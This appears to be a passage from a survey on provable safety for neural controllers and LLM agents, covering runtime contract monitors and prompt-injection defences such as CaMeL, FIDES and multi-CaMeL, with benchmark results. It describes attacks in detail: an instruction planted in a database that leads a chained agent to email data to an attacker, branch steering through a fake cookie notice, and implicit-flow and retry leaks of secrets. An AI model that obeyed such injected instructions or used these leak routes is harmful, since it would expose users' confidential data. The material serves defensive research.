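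Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and needs 40 metres to stop. A network estimates the distance ten times a second, with an error of at most 3 metres, and the controller brakes once the estimate is 45 metres or less. If an estimate is above 45 metres, the true distance is above 42. The car moves 2 metres before the next estimate, so it is still more than 40 metres away when that estimate is made. The same reasoning applies to each later estimate, so the car always begins braking in time if it is more than 40 metres away at the first estimate.

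*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same step-by-step argument to controllers that are neural networks. Analysts first prove that any controller that meets a certain condition keeps the system safe. A verification program then tries to prove, from the network alone, that no relevant input makes it break the condition. If the program succeeds, this analysis of one component in isolation establishes that the network and the machine it controls are safe together after any number of steps, provided that the equations for the machine's movement are accurate.

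Analysts can also work backwards and calculate how much error the rest of the system tolerates. If the car braked at an estimate of 50 metres, it could tolerate errors of up to 8 metres, but it would brake earlier than necessary more often. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) is one of several works on deriving assumptions for systems with learned parts.

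For camera images, the error bound is usually statistical. If a network exceeds the bound on 1 image in 10,000 and processes ten images a second, it does so 3.6 times an hour on average. Most of these violations would do no harm, because only an error near the braking point matters and the next image may correct it. In fog, however, the network may exceed the bound on many images in a row, and an error rate measured in clear weather is a poor guide to how often that happens.

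### Contracts enforced from outside a language model

Language models take free text and respond partly at random, so *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses contracts that an agent has to satisfy only with some probability. It measures the combined reliability of several such agents without assuming that they fail independently.

A separate program can instead check what a model does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about authorised refunds, and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service authorises €50 and the agent tries to refund €80, the agent has broken its guarantee. If the service supplies invalid information, the assumption has failed and the contract no longer requires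 anything of the agent. The monitor distinguishes these two cases, which helps to trace a failure to the right component.

*Soteria* (2026) attaches conditions to each tool's inputs and outputs and adds rules about the order of calls. One rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up. Like the program that checks every payment, this check works only if no action can bypass it. Even then, the agent can look up the wrong reservation and cancel it.

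### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Some designs aim to limit what an agent can do with untrusted text, even if a prompt injection manipulates the model that reads it. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a formal check of the agent's plan, describes CaMeL as two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. The first model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. The second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. The interpreter carries out the plan, tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call.

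Suppose the payroll manager asks the assistant to answer today's requests for documents. The plan is to read the emails, have the second model extract each requested file name and reply address, find the files and send them. An email can't add a step to this plan, such as deleting files, but the false auditor can still request the salary list and give an outside reply address. The interpreter blocks the reply if the tags allow only payroll staff to read the list.

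The first protection, *control-flow integrity*, confines the agent to a plan that comes from trusted information. The second depends on the policies and therefore on the people who write them. *SPA* (2026) points out that guarantees based on detailed policies are only as good as the policy for each tool.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can refer to it by name or get a restricted answer about it, such as yes or no. The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of ordinary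 tasks completed when there was no attack and, from separate runs, the number of successful attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1. But security lowered the average completion rate from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

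The absence of successful attacks also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from might label the data less accurately.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A figure for CaMeL's usefulness is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the checks were on.

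*APPA* (2026), a later design, completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of those attacks is about 0.2%, but an attacker who adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because a plan written in advance has to anticipate everything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a CaMeL design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With the design in place, the model completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt.

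### Secured agents that lose the guarantee when joined

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that each use CaMeL are still secure when they work together. They built a system in which an orchestrator instructs a database agent and a notification agent, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

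CaMeL worked as intended in the database agent and the orchestrator, whose plans did not change. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the attacker's instruction in it, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as a trusted request from its user, so it planned to send a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

In assume-guarantee terms, each agent guarantees control-flow integrity on the assumption that its user's instructions are trustworthy. This assumption held for the orchestrator, whose user was a human, but not for the notification agent, whose user was the orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same problem exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one source of untrusted data, as long as the agents can follow simple instructions such as passing one tool's result to another.

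Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. Every agent's assumption then holds, so the agents' guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

The researchers ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. With CaMeL in each agent, three of the five models had no successful attacks, so testers who used only those models would have missed the flaw, although the proof shows it exists.

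On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, individual CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may therefore lose less performance to the protection, but the loss was still substantial for these two.

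Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that share memory or send messages in loops. They also ran their experiments without data policies, so the results concern only control-flow integrity.

### Attacks and leaks that the guarantees allow

An attacker who can't change a plan may still influence which of its branches the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The agent's plan already includes closing such notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The agent never leaves its plan, so control-flow integrity holds. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but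 versions of the attack got past both defences.

Information can also leak through an action that an agent doesn't take. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, based on an example that Fenton published decades ago. Suppose a plan contains these steps:

1. Set two variables, *rich* and *temp*, to true.
2. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *temp* to false.
3. If *temp* is true, set *rich* to false.
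4. If *rich* is true, send an email to an outsider.

If the balance is high, the plan skips the change in step 3, so *rich* stays true and the email goes out. CaMeL tags a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it, so *rich* is not tagged here. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is high, whatever the email contains. An attacker can't insert these steps directly, because the planning model receives only the user's request, but the model might write similar steps by accident.

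Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL reruns a plan that fails, and whether a policy blocked the plan can depend on a secret. One failure reveals at most one bit, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

They then developed a programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The theorem allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. It also allows programmers to explicitly mark untrusted data as trustworthy, so a reviewer can see where they did.

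FIDES offers a weaker guarantee. It restricts the direct copying of secrets but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls, because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking such inferences would make agents too restricted to be useful. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. If an agent takes longer to reply when a confidential file exists, an outsider who times the replies can learn that the file exists even though every label is correct.
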